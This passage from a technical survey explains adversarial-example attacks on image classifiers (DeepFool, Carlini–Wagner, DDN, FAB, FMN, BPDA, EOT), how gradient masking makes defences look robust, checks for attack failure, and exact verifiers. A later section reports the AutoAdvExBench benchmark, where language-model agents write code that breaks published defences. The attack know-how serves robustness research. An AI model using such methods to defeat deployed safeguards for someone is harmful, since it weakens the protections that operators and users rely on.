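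The same idea works for the L∞ norm, where DeepFool divides the gap by the sum of the absolute values of the gap's gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the result. In the two-pixel case this is 0.3/3 = 0.1, the same change that FGSM needed. DeepFool computes this step size from the gap, whereas the user has to choose it for FGSM. On the one-pixel classifier where FGSM jumped over the adversarial examples between 0.54 and 0.58, DeepFool's first step goes from 0.5 to 0.54, and the extra 2% moves it into that range.

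DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the L2 length of its average change was 3.0% of the image's, compared with 3.9% for the L-BFGS search and 13% for FGSM. DeepFool took 0.22 seconds per image on a laptop, while L-BFGS took more than 7 seconds and FGSM took 0.05. FGSM was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and because its sign step suits the L∞ norm better than L2. Under L∞, its changes were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

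Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call DeepFool greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest change. It stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, even if another point further along the boundary is closer to the original image. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) describe DeepFool as fast but say its solutions are not competitive with those of later attacks.

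### The Carlini–Wagner attack

For several years the standard for short L2 changes was a much slower attack. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built it to test a defence called defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image. The L2 version replaces the constraint with a penalty and minimises

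‖r‖₂² + c · max(m(x + r), 0).

While the classifier is correct, minimizing the second term lowers the margin. Once the margin is negative, that term is zero and the attack only minimizes the perturbation's length. Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and search over w. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixels don't need clipping.

The constant c is hard to choose. On the two-pixel classifier, the minimum lies at r = −(c/2) · (2, −1), where the margin is 0.3 − 2.5c. If c is below 0.12, this minimum falls short of the boundary, and further descent will not help. Any larger c puts the exact minimum on the boundary, but an attack with a limited number of steps may not reach it, and a heavy penalty can leave the attack well past the boundary. In a linear problem, the smallest sufficient c is 2m(x)/‖g‖₂², so an image with the same margin but a gradient ten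 times shorter needs a c a hundred times as large. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ from one image to another, a factor of about 65,000.

The attack therefore runs a binary search for c on each image. It minimises the whole expression for one value of c, then starts again with a smaller value if the attack succeeded or a larger one if it failed. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software library, keeps the closest adversarial example found for any value of c. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes the attack as powerful but often much slower than others, and suggests fixing c to save time. Pintor and colleagues allowed nine values of c and up to 250 steps for each, or up to 2,250 steps per image. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet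 photographs.

### DDN: a length that follows the label

Rony and colleagues got rid of c by separating the length of the change from its direction. Their attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), lets the gradient choose the direction and sets the length by a simple rule. It starts with ε = 1 and repeats these steps:

1. Add to the change r a step of fixed length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
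2. If the current point is adversarial, multiply ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale r to have length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to between 0 and 1.

DDN returns the closest adversarial example it finds. It sets the length of the perturbation using only the predicted label, so it doesn't need to balance distance against loss.

On the two-pixel classifier, the gradient always points the same way, so the attack only has to find the perturbation's length, ε. With γ = 0.05 and no pixel limits, ε rises once to 1.05 and then falls by 5% per step, reaching 0.1349 after 41 steps. The next value, 0.1282, is too short to cause an error, so ε rises again to 0.1346, and two steps later it is 0.1343. The true distance is 0.1342. One decrease and one increase together multiply ε by 1 − γ², or 0.9975 here, so the search can adjust ε more finely than by 5%.

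DDN found adversarial examples at L2 distances comparable to those from Carlini and Wagner's attack in as few as 100 iterations. On ImageNet, when any wrong label counted as success, it found smaller changes than their attack did and processed 1,000 images in under ten minutes. But DDN works only for L2. Pintor and colleagues explain that forcing every change to have length exactly ε is a problem in other norms, especially L0, which counts the changed pixels, and L1, which adds up the sizes of the changes, because it restricts how the attack can explore nearby points.

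### FAB: walking along the boundary

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), already familiar as a part of AutoAttack, takes DeepFool's linear approximation and adds a pull towards the original image. At each step it picks the nearest approximate boundary, as DeepFool does, and computes two points on it: the point p closest to the current position and the point q closest to the original image. It then moves to

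(1 − a) · p + a · q,

where the weight a depends on how far the current position and the original image are from that boundary, and has a cap such as 0.1. FAB also stretches both moves slightly, by 5% for example, to help it cross. When the new point is adversarial, it moves back a tenth of the way to the image before continuing.

At the first step the current position is the original image, so p and q coincide and FAB behaves like DeepFool, but the two attacks differ after that. Suppose the search on the two-pixel classifier has reached the adversarial example (0.4, 0.6), which is 0.283 from the image. Then p is (0.52, 0.54) and q is (0.48, 0.46). With a = 0.1 and no stretching, the new point is (0.516, 0.532). It is on the boundary, only 0.156 from the image, and slightly closer than p to q, the boundary point nearest the image.

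*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* presents versions of its attack for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. The attack has no penalty constant, but its ordinary form needs the gradient of every class score at each step, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

### FMN: estimating the length first

Pintor and colleagues' fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) combines DDN's changing perturbation length with PGD's projection. It works for the L0 (number of changed values), L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Each iteration adjusts the limit ε and takes one PGD step within it.

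Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the limit by DeepFool's linear estimate:

ε = ‖r‖ + m(x + r) / ‖g‖,

where FMN measures the gradient g by its L2 length for an L2 limit and by the sum of its absolute values for an L∞ limit. On the two-pixel classifier, the first estimate is already correct: 0.134 for L2 and 0.1 for L∞. DDN took 41 steps to get there because it started from an arbitrary length of 1.

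After the first success, the rule resembles DDN's. FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the current point is adversarial and by 1 + γ when it isn't, and it never lets a reduction leave ε above the best distance so far. The factor γ shrinks along a cosine curve, from 0.05 or 0.3 at the start to 0.0001 at the end, so the swings across the boundary die down. The PGD step is

r ← r − α · g / ‖g‖₂,

followed by projection onto the current limit and clipping of the pixels. The step size α shrinks along the same kind of curve. Unlike DDN, FMN shortens a change only if it exceeds ε, and it follows the gradient of the margin instead of cross-entropy. It can also start from an image of another class, after ten rounds of binary search along the line between the two images.

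Pintor and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset. The table shows the median L2 distance each attack found on three networks and, in brackets, the number of forward passes it needed to get within 10% of its own result at 1,000 passes.

| Attack | Ordinary MNIST network | MNIST network trained on PGD | CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.49 (110) | 4.22 (799) | 0.67 (67) |
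| DDN | 1.46 (12) | 1.71 (136) | 0.64 (13) |
| FAB | 1.45 (14) | 1.36 (60) | 0.66 (18) |
| FMN | 1.41 (16) | 1.23 (94) | 0.61 (28) |

On the MNIST network trained on PGD, Carlini–Wagner was the slowest attack and gave the least accurate estimate of the median boundary distance. Half of the images had an adversarial example within 1.23, so the true median is at most 1.23, but Carlini–Wagner's estimate was more than three times that.

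These distances are each attack's best from 10 to 16 runs per image, with different settings or starting points. When all images shared one configuration, DDN found a smaller distance than FMN on the ordinary MNIST network (1.47 versus 1.61), and the two were almost equal on the CIFAR-10 network. FMN's L2 advantage therefore depends partly on tuning. Its clearest gains were in the L1 norm. For L∞, it found distances close to FAB's, typically in 5 to 22 passes, and each pass on CIFAR-10 took less than a third as long as FAB's.

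Although FMN searches for the nearest error, it matched or beat PGD at a fixed distance limit on two networks. With 1,000 passes on ResNet18, an ImageNet network, FMN fooled the network within an L∞ distance of 0.0004 on 55.2% of images, compared with 51.0% for PGD. On the second network, both attacks reached 49.0%. FMN had more difficulty with robust networks, where Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the image hinder its first steps.

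### HO-FMN: choosing the settings for each network

FMN still used a fixed loss, a fixed method for turning gradients into steps, and a fixed step-size schedule. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) proposed tuning all three, but not the rule for ε, because that rule adjusts only a single number. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) developed this into a full procedure in *HO-FMN* and tested it under the L∞ norm.

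Their version can use the margin loss, cross-entropy, or DLR (the rescaled margin loss from AutoAttack). The optimizer can be gradient descent with momentum, or Adam or AdaMax, which adapt the step size for each pixel. Gradient descent also needs a step-size schedule, either the cosine curve or a rule that cuts the step for an image when its loss stops improving. With three losses and four optimizer options, there are 12 combinations.

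For each combination, the procedure runs 32 trials of 200 steps on a batch of 128 images and looks for the settings that give the smallest median distance. It picks settings for the first eight trials almost at random. It then uses a statistical model of the results so far to choose settings for the other 24, balancing those that look good against those whose performance is still uncertain. One set of trials took about four and a half minutes. At that speed, tuning all 12 combinations takes roughly 50 minutes per network.

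Mura and colleagues also changed two parts of FMN itself. They dropped the initial linear estimate and started with no limit on ε, because the estimate would need an extra gradient whenever the loss isn't the margin. For L∞, they used the gradient's sign instead of dividing the gradient by its L2 length. This division makes each pixel move very little when an image has thousands of values, which is why Pintor and colleagues had to try initial step sizes of up to 1,000.

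The tests covered 12 robust networks from RobustBench, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet, with 1,000 test images for each dataset. The best combination for each of the nine CIFAR-10 networks used the DLR loss, and six of those combinations also used plain descent and the cosine schedule. Those six are close to the original FMN, so much of the gain may come from the loss and the tuned step sizes. At 8/255, the top combination lowered accuracy under attack by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with the original FMN.

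HO-FMN's advantage over Auto-PGD is much smaller. Mura and colleagues report that HO-FMN beat the better of two Auto-PGD versions on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks, but that count uses whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images. The combination that ranked first in tuning won on four networks, tied on one and lost on four. The winning margins were also small. On one network, 71.7% of images were still classified correctly under the best combination and 71.8% under Auto-PGD, a difference of one image. On the three ImageNet networks, the top combination won each time, by 0.5 to 1.1 points at 4/255. These tests ran Auto-PGD without random starts and did not include the other parts of AutoAttack.

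The case for HO-FMN is stronger when the aim is the whole curve. Mura and colleagues got distances from Auto-PGD by running it five times per image in a binary search over ε between 0 and 32/255. On a batch of 128 images, this took 18 to 20 seconds and gave a median distance of 0.054, while HO-FMN took about 5 seconds and gave 0.053. The medians are effectively equal, since the binary search only resolves ε to within 1/255, about 0.004. These times exclude HO-FMN's tuning, which is worthwhile only when there are many images to attack.

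Scionis and colleagues later put FMN's rule for ε inside Auto-PGD, so that a single run returns a distance. They then chose mixtures of attacks for a given budget of forward and backward passes. Their L∞ mixture for 4,000 passes gives 800 to FMN and the rest to the modified Auto-PGD. DDN was a candidate for the L2 mixtures but received no passes, even with a budget of 12,000.

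## When do fast attacks miss an adversarial example that exists?

Consider a classifier that takes a single number x and has the margin

m(x) = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The original image is x = 0 and ε is 1. For simplicity, the attack can move x anywhere from −1 to 1. ReLU(x − 0.5) is zero until x reaches 0.5, so the margin stays at 1 up to there, then falls, crossing zero at 0.75 and reaching −1 at x = 1. Every x above 0.75 is an adversarial example. But the gradient at x = 0 is zero, so its sign is zero too, and neither FGSM nor any step of the basic iterative method changes the image. DeepFool would have to divide by zero.

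Random starts make PGD more likely to find an adversarial example. If PGD starts in the quarter of the range above 0.5, the gradient is −4 and leads directly to an adversarial example, but if it starts below 0.5, it never moves. A random start therefore succeeds with probability 0.25, and ten independent starts all fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 5.6%.

The odds get much worse with more inputs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. Suppose the margin is 1 − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5), where s is the smallest of just ten input values. The attack has a gradient to follow only if all ten start above 0.5, which happens about once in a million starts.

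This condition, in which a network's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that exist, is called gradient masking. But an attack can also miss an example on a network with useful gradients. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, explain that gradient search easily gets stuck in a local minimum, and that even an impractical number of steps doesn't guarantee success. They describe images on small networks that PGD cannot break and the best verifiers cannot prove robust. SoundnessBench, a test set for verifiers, contains networks deliberately trained to have known counterexamples that escape attacks. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. The one-number classifier has only two, so checking both finds x = 1 immediately, but in general the number of possible pieces doubles with every ReLU.

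### Gradients that vanish or do not exist

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They examined nine defences accepted by the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018, all of which claimed, without proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and his co-authors defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits set in the defences' own papers. They could not refute the robustness claims for the other two, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it.

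The simplest cause is a saturated cross-entropy loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when the network is nearly certain. Dividing the scores by a constant doesn't always fix this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied a CIFAR-10 defence that computes a list of features and picks the class whose fixed target point is nearest to them. Its highest score was typically near 0 and the rest near −200. Rescaling the scores lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. When they dropped cross-entropy and instead moved the features directly towards the target point of each wrong class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

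Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become six ones followed by four zeros. The derivative of the code is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the code changes.

Athalye and his co-authors introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) as a remedy. The attack runs the real network forwards, but in the backward pass it replaces the step whose gradient is unusable with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Suppose a defence rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth and the margin is 0.35 minus the rounded value. At x = 0.2 the margin is 0.15 and the true gradient is zero. Rounding barely changes its input, so BPDA treats its derivative as 1. The gradient becomes −1, the attack raises x, and at x = 0.5 the real margin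 is −0.15. The attack uses the approximate gradient only to guide the search and checks the result on the real network, so an adversarial example found this way is as valid as any other.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), a thermometer-encoded network had 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. A version that also used adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%. That is worse than the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, probably because the encoded network had trained against an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

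Fast attacks can also fail when a defence runs a very long computation, because backpropagating through that many steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend, another of the nine defences, runs a generative model over the image to clean it before classification. Its designers had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of this gradient problem and the computation required. BPDA avoids the problem by skipping the cleaning step in the backward pass, and it cut accuracy from 46% to 9%. Defense-GAN, the one defence that was only partially broken, works in a similar way on MNIST, and BPDA succeeded on 45% of images.

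### Gradients that change at random

A defence can also randomise its computation, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is +0.6 in 40% of the random draws and −0.2 in the other 60%. The average is +0.12, so raising the pixel value raises the loss on average. But an attack that computes the gradient from a single draw will lower the pixel value 60% of the time.

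Against a randomized defence, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws before each step. One of the ICLR defences randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they called testing over more random patterns computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten trials.

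That strict count is justified because a randomised classifier sometimes errs by chance. Tramèr and colleagues found one that misclassified unaltered MNIST images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could defeat that classifier by submitting the same image repeatedly.

An attack on a randomised defence can also miss adversarial examples if it averages at the wrong stage. A defence called mixup inference blends the input with other images at random and averages the resulting scores. Its designers tested it by running several separate attacks and averaging the finished perturbations, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging perturbations from failed attacks is unlikely to produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues instead put the blending inside the attack and averaged over it at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

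### Curved and rugged surfaces

FGSM can step past the adversarial examples where the margin curves sharply, as it did with the margin |x − 0.56| − 0.02. Networks trained on one-step attacks can learn this kind of curvature, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

Smaller steps help when the loss surface has a single bend, but not when it has many local peaks, because the search climbs the nearest peak and stops. Logit pairing produced surfaces with many peaks. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits, or class scores, to an image and its adversarial counterpart. They reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two versions that take less compute because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing makes the scores of unaltered images resemble one another, and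 logit squeezing keeps all scores small.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues searched over step sizes and numbers of iterations, then added random restarts. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01, and the stronger one took 200 steps of about 0.2. On the other two datasets, with ε = 16/255, the default attack took 10 steps of 2/255, and the stronger one took 400 steps of 4/255. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test images that were still classified correctly under attack.

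| Training method and dataset | Default PGD | Stronger PGD, one start | Stronger PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, Tiny ImageNet | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

The last column used 10,000 starts on MNIST and 100 on the other datasets. An MNIST image that was never misclassified had been attacked with two million gradient steps. The adversarially trained network serves as a control, because the same attack lowered its accuracy by only about seven points. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a loss high enough to guarantee an error.

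Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the two computationally fast methods only make adversarial examples harder to find. They were less certain about adversarial logit pairing. On MNIST, a network trained with it still had 88.9% accuracy after the strongest attack, but they could not tell whether the network was really robust or the training had again distorted the loss surface.

The k-winners-take-all defence, designed to make gradients useless, produces an even more rugged surface. In each layer, it keeps only the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image changes which outputs are kept, so the scores jump. The gradient is valid only within a small region between jumps and can't be used to predict the next one. When Tramèr and colleagues ran 400 steps of PGD, the loss fluctuated wildly and adversarial examples turned up seemingly by chance.

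Averaging the gradient at 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image before each of 100 steps gave a usable direction. Averaging also works on the one-number classifier, where the mean gradient from −1 to 1 is −1, which correctly indicates that the margin falls as x rises. On CIFAR-10, the averaged attack reduced the accuracy under attack of an ordinary k-winners-take-all network from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and that of an adversarially trained one from 50.0% to 0.16%.

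### Stopping too soon

Some attacks fail although nothing is wrong with the gradient. One defence trained several networks together and encouraged them to disagree about the wrong classes. Its designers tested it with ten PGD steps of size ε/10. Ten such steps can move a value by at most ε, so a search that starts at one edge of the permitted range can't get past the middle. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time, with ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-10:

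| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Published evaluation | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three starts | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeating that attack | 0% |

Running more than 250 steps made no difference, so by the usual standard the search had converged. But it had still failed on a tenth of the images, all of which had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The attack that found the last of these examples starts far from the image, at a point the network misclassifies, and moves along the decision boundary towards the image.

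Because of programming errors, an attack can find an adversarial example but fail to return it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when that point wasn't adversarial and an earlier one was. Cinà and colleagues found five further programming errors in attack code and reported that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. AttackBench therefore keeps the best adversarial example from the whole search, whatever the attack returns.

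### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers attempted one. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and used existing techniques to lower the accuracy or detection rate of every one. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

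Fast attacks have often missed adversarial examples because they were maximising the wrong loss. Even a perfect optimiser fails if the highest loss is not at an adversarial example. For example, suppose an attack on a ten-class classifier compares two inputs. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.30 and each of the others about 0.08, so the classifier is right and the cross-entropy loss is 1.20. At the second, the correct class has probability 0.45 and a wrong class 0.50, so the classifier is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that keeps the input with the higher loss will discard the adversarial example. The margin loss avoids this problem because it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong.

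Choosing a loss is harder when the defence rejects suspicious inputs. One detector adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift too far towards another class. PGD tends to produce wrong answers with abnormally high confidence, and a minimum-norm attack produces inputs so close to the boundary that noise changes their label. The detector catches both, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the attempts, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

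"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concluded that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences it examined, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". But its attacks were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences.

### Working out why an attack failed

An impossibly high accuracy under attack is the clearest sign that the attack has failed. One of the thirteen defences reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.5. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, so its true accuracy under attack is at most 10%, the share of test images in any one class. The designers had argued that their defence did not mask gradients, because accuracy fell quickly at first as the limit increased. The attack failed because a chain of exponentials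 and logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed this chain, used the margin loss and added restarts, which lowered accuracy at a limit of 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of obfuscated gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterated one;
- an attack that does not use the network's gradients does better than one that does;
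- an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

Four of the signs appear when someone attacks the one-number classifier from x = 0 without random starts. The attack fails at any limit, raising the limit doesn't help, one random sample in eight is an adversarial example, and a search that uses no gradients therefore does better. The one-step sign is absent because one-step and iterative gradient attacks fail equally.

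The list is incomplete, as Athalye and colleagues warned it might be. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had come to treat it as a sufficient test anyway. They point to defences that inject random noise into the network. The apparent robustness of these defences often comes mainly from obfuscated gradients.

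Pintor and colleagues replaced judgement by eye with six automatic checks, each with its own remedy:

| Failure | How the check detects it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No gradient | The gradient is zero or the computation returns an error | BPDA or a more stable loss |
| Unstable loss | Across 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient, as in EOT |
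| Lost success | An earlier point was adversarial but the last one is not | Return the best point |
| Unfinished search | The best loss still changed by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | More steps or a different step size |
| Failed transfer | The result fools a simplified copy of the network but not the defended one | Attack the whole defence |
| Stuck search | An attack with no limit fails | Change the loss |

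Pintor and colleagues recommend starting with the first two checks on about ten images, since a long attack is pointless if the gradients are useless. The third and fourth checks use the record of the search. A plot of the loss at each step gives much the same information. If the loss is still improving at the end, the attack needs more steps, and if it jumps up and down, the gradients may be noisy. The first four remedies are fairly mechanical. The last two require someone to understand the defence, and Pintor and colleagues say they are hard to automate.

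A stronger attack may still succeed when none of the checks reports a problem. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none. A reported problem also needs careful interpretation. They ran Auto-PGD with no limit on perturbation size against six published robust networks, and it failed on at least two of the ten images tested for each network. This proves that the search can get stuck, but not that these networks have undiscovered adversarial examples within the usual limit of 8/255.

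### What AutoAttack repairs

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid the most common of these mistakes. The DLR loss deals with saturated cross-entropy, Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size, and Square Attack needs no gradient. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD alone, with each of the two losses, against seven defences whose original evaluations had been too optimistic, then applied their own remedies. The table gives the accuracy on 100 test images.

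| Defence | Original evaluation | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | After remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Ensemble trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on ease of attack | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
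| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |

For the first four defences, at least one loss gives nearly the right answer without manual work. Both losses are needed, because cross-entropy fails on distillation and DLR fails on the two defences that reject inputs. In one of those two, the scores tend to become nearly equal, so the denominator of DLR shrinks almost to zero.

Auto-PGD isn't enough for the bottom three defences. It doesn't average over randomness, so it overstates the accuracy of the random transformations, and it has the same difficulty with the jumps in k-winners-take-all. It can't run through JPEG compression, which has no derivative, so Pintor and colleagues attacked the network without the compression and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Most of them failed to fool it.

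The full AutoAttack might do better on some of these, since the experiment left out FAB and Square Attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that attacks that use only the model's scores can match or beat gradient attacks when the gradients are masked, but do poorly against randomised defences. AutoAttack now warns the user about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags an entry when accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. Either warning is a reason to design an attack by hand.

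### Can software adapt the attack?

Adaptive AutoAttack automates more of the work by trying many combinations of losses and settings. It lowers accuracy somewhat further than AutoAttack, according to Pintor and colleagues, but takes much more computation. It is still limited to a fixed set of options, and a new defence may need a new loss or a surrogate for a component that nobody has attacked before.

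Language models can write such code, and *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could break defences without human help. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 from a self-study course, which use similar ideas in much cleaner code. An agent (a language model that can run programs and react to the results) received a defence's source code and 1,000 images. The agent succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

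The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 defences in the course exercises, but only 6 of the 51 published ones. The attacks cost between about $0.50 and $4 per defence. These scores date from March 2025, and newer models may do better. The results already qualify the claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That claim is still reasonable for any fixed procedure, but an agent can read an unfamiliar defence and write an attack for it.

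Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four stages, which shows where it got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made FGSM work on 13 and PGD on 11. Some failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Others were familiar problems with gradients. In one run, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that was just the sum of the input pixels, so FGSM stepped in a useless direction. When FGSM worked and PGD did not, the cause was obfuscated gradients, and the agent never found the right fix.

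## How close do fast attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation?

A minimum-norm attack can succeed and still overestimate the distance to the decision boundary. To measure this error, researchers need the true distance, which an exact solver can compute for small networks.

### Computing the true distance

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, an ordinary linear program finds the nearest adversarial example in the L∞ norm. The hard part is choosing the piece. A mixed-integer program leaves that choice to the solver by giving each ReLU a switch, a, which is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. If the input z to a ReLU always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four conditions fix its output y:

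y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

With a = 0 they force y to be 0, and with a = 1 they force it to equal z.

The classifier with the margin 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), on which FGSM failed at x = 0, has one ReLU. When the ReLU is inactive, the margin is 1, so there is no adversarial example. When it is active, the margin is 3 − 4x, which reaches zero at x = 0.75. The distance from x = 0 to the decision boundary is therefore exactly 0.75.

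A solver can't try every combination of switches in a network with hundreds of ReLUs, so it begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem easy but allows behaviour that the real network doesn't have. In the example, where x can range from −1 to 1, setting the switch to 0.5 lets the margin reach zero at x = 0, so the solver can only prove that the distance is at least 0. Fixing the switch at 0 or 1 raises this lower bound to 0.75. On a larger network, the solver keeps fixing switches until its lower bound equals the distance of the closest adversarial example it has found. If time runs out first, the smallest distance is only known to lie between those two values.

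Reluplex, another exact solver, extends the simplex method for linear programs to handle ReLUs. It determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε, so a binary search over ε can narrow down the distance to the nearest one.

### The first comparisons

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used the Reluplex solver to compare the perturbations found by Carlini and Wagner's attack with the smallest possible ones. The test covered 90 MNIST samples and an architecture with about 20,000 parameters. The paper also found that adversarial training increased the smallest possible perturbation by a factor of 4.2. Masked gradients could not have produced that increase, because Reluplex doesn't use gradients to search.

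*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, introduced the complete verifier MIPVerify and compared it with PGD at fixed limits on perturbation size. On one MNIST network, trained to be easy to certify, PGD caused errors on 4.11% of the 10,000 test images at an L∞ limit of 0.1. MIPVerify found errors on 4.38% and certified the rest, so PGD missed only 27 images. However, a count at one limit doesn't show how much larger PGD's successful perturbations were than the smallest possible ones.

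### A comparison on 18 networks

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, measured that distance on a much larger scale. They drew about 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept those on which MIPVerify never crashed, which left 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways: on ordinary images, on PGD examples, and on PGD examples with pruning and an extra loss that make the network easier for a solver to analyze. The 18 networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

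The attack pool contained FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner, uniform random noise, and an attack by Brendel and Bethge that starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary towards the image. All distances were in the L∞ norm. For attacks that need a fixed distance limit, Marro and Lombardi searched for the smallest limit at which each one succeeded. They kept the closest adversarial example in the pool and then ran MIPVerify, giving the solver that example's distance as a starting point. This saves time without biasing the answer, because the solver still has to prove that nothing closer exists.

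The table gives the pool's overestimate: how much larger its average distance was than the true average.

| Architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | PGD training | PGD training, solver-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.51% | 2.48% | 2.14% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.38% | 4.34% | 4.80% |
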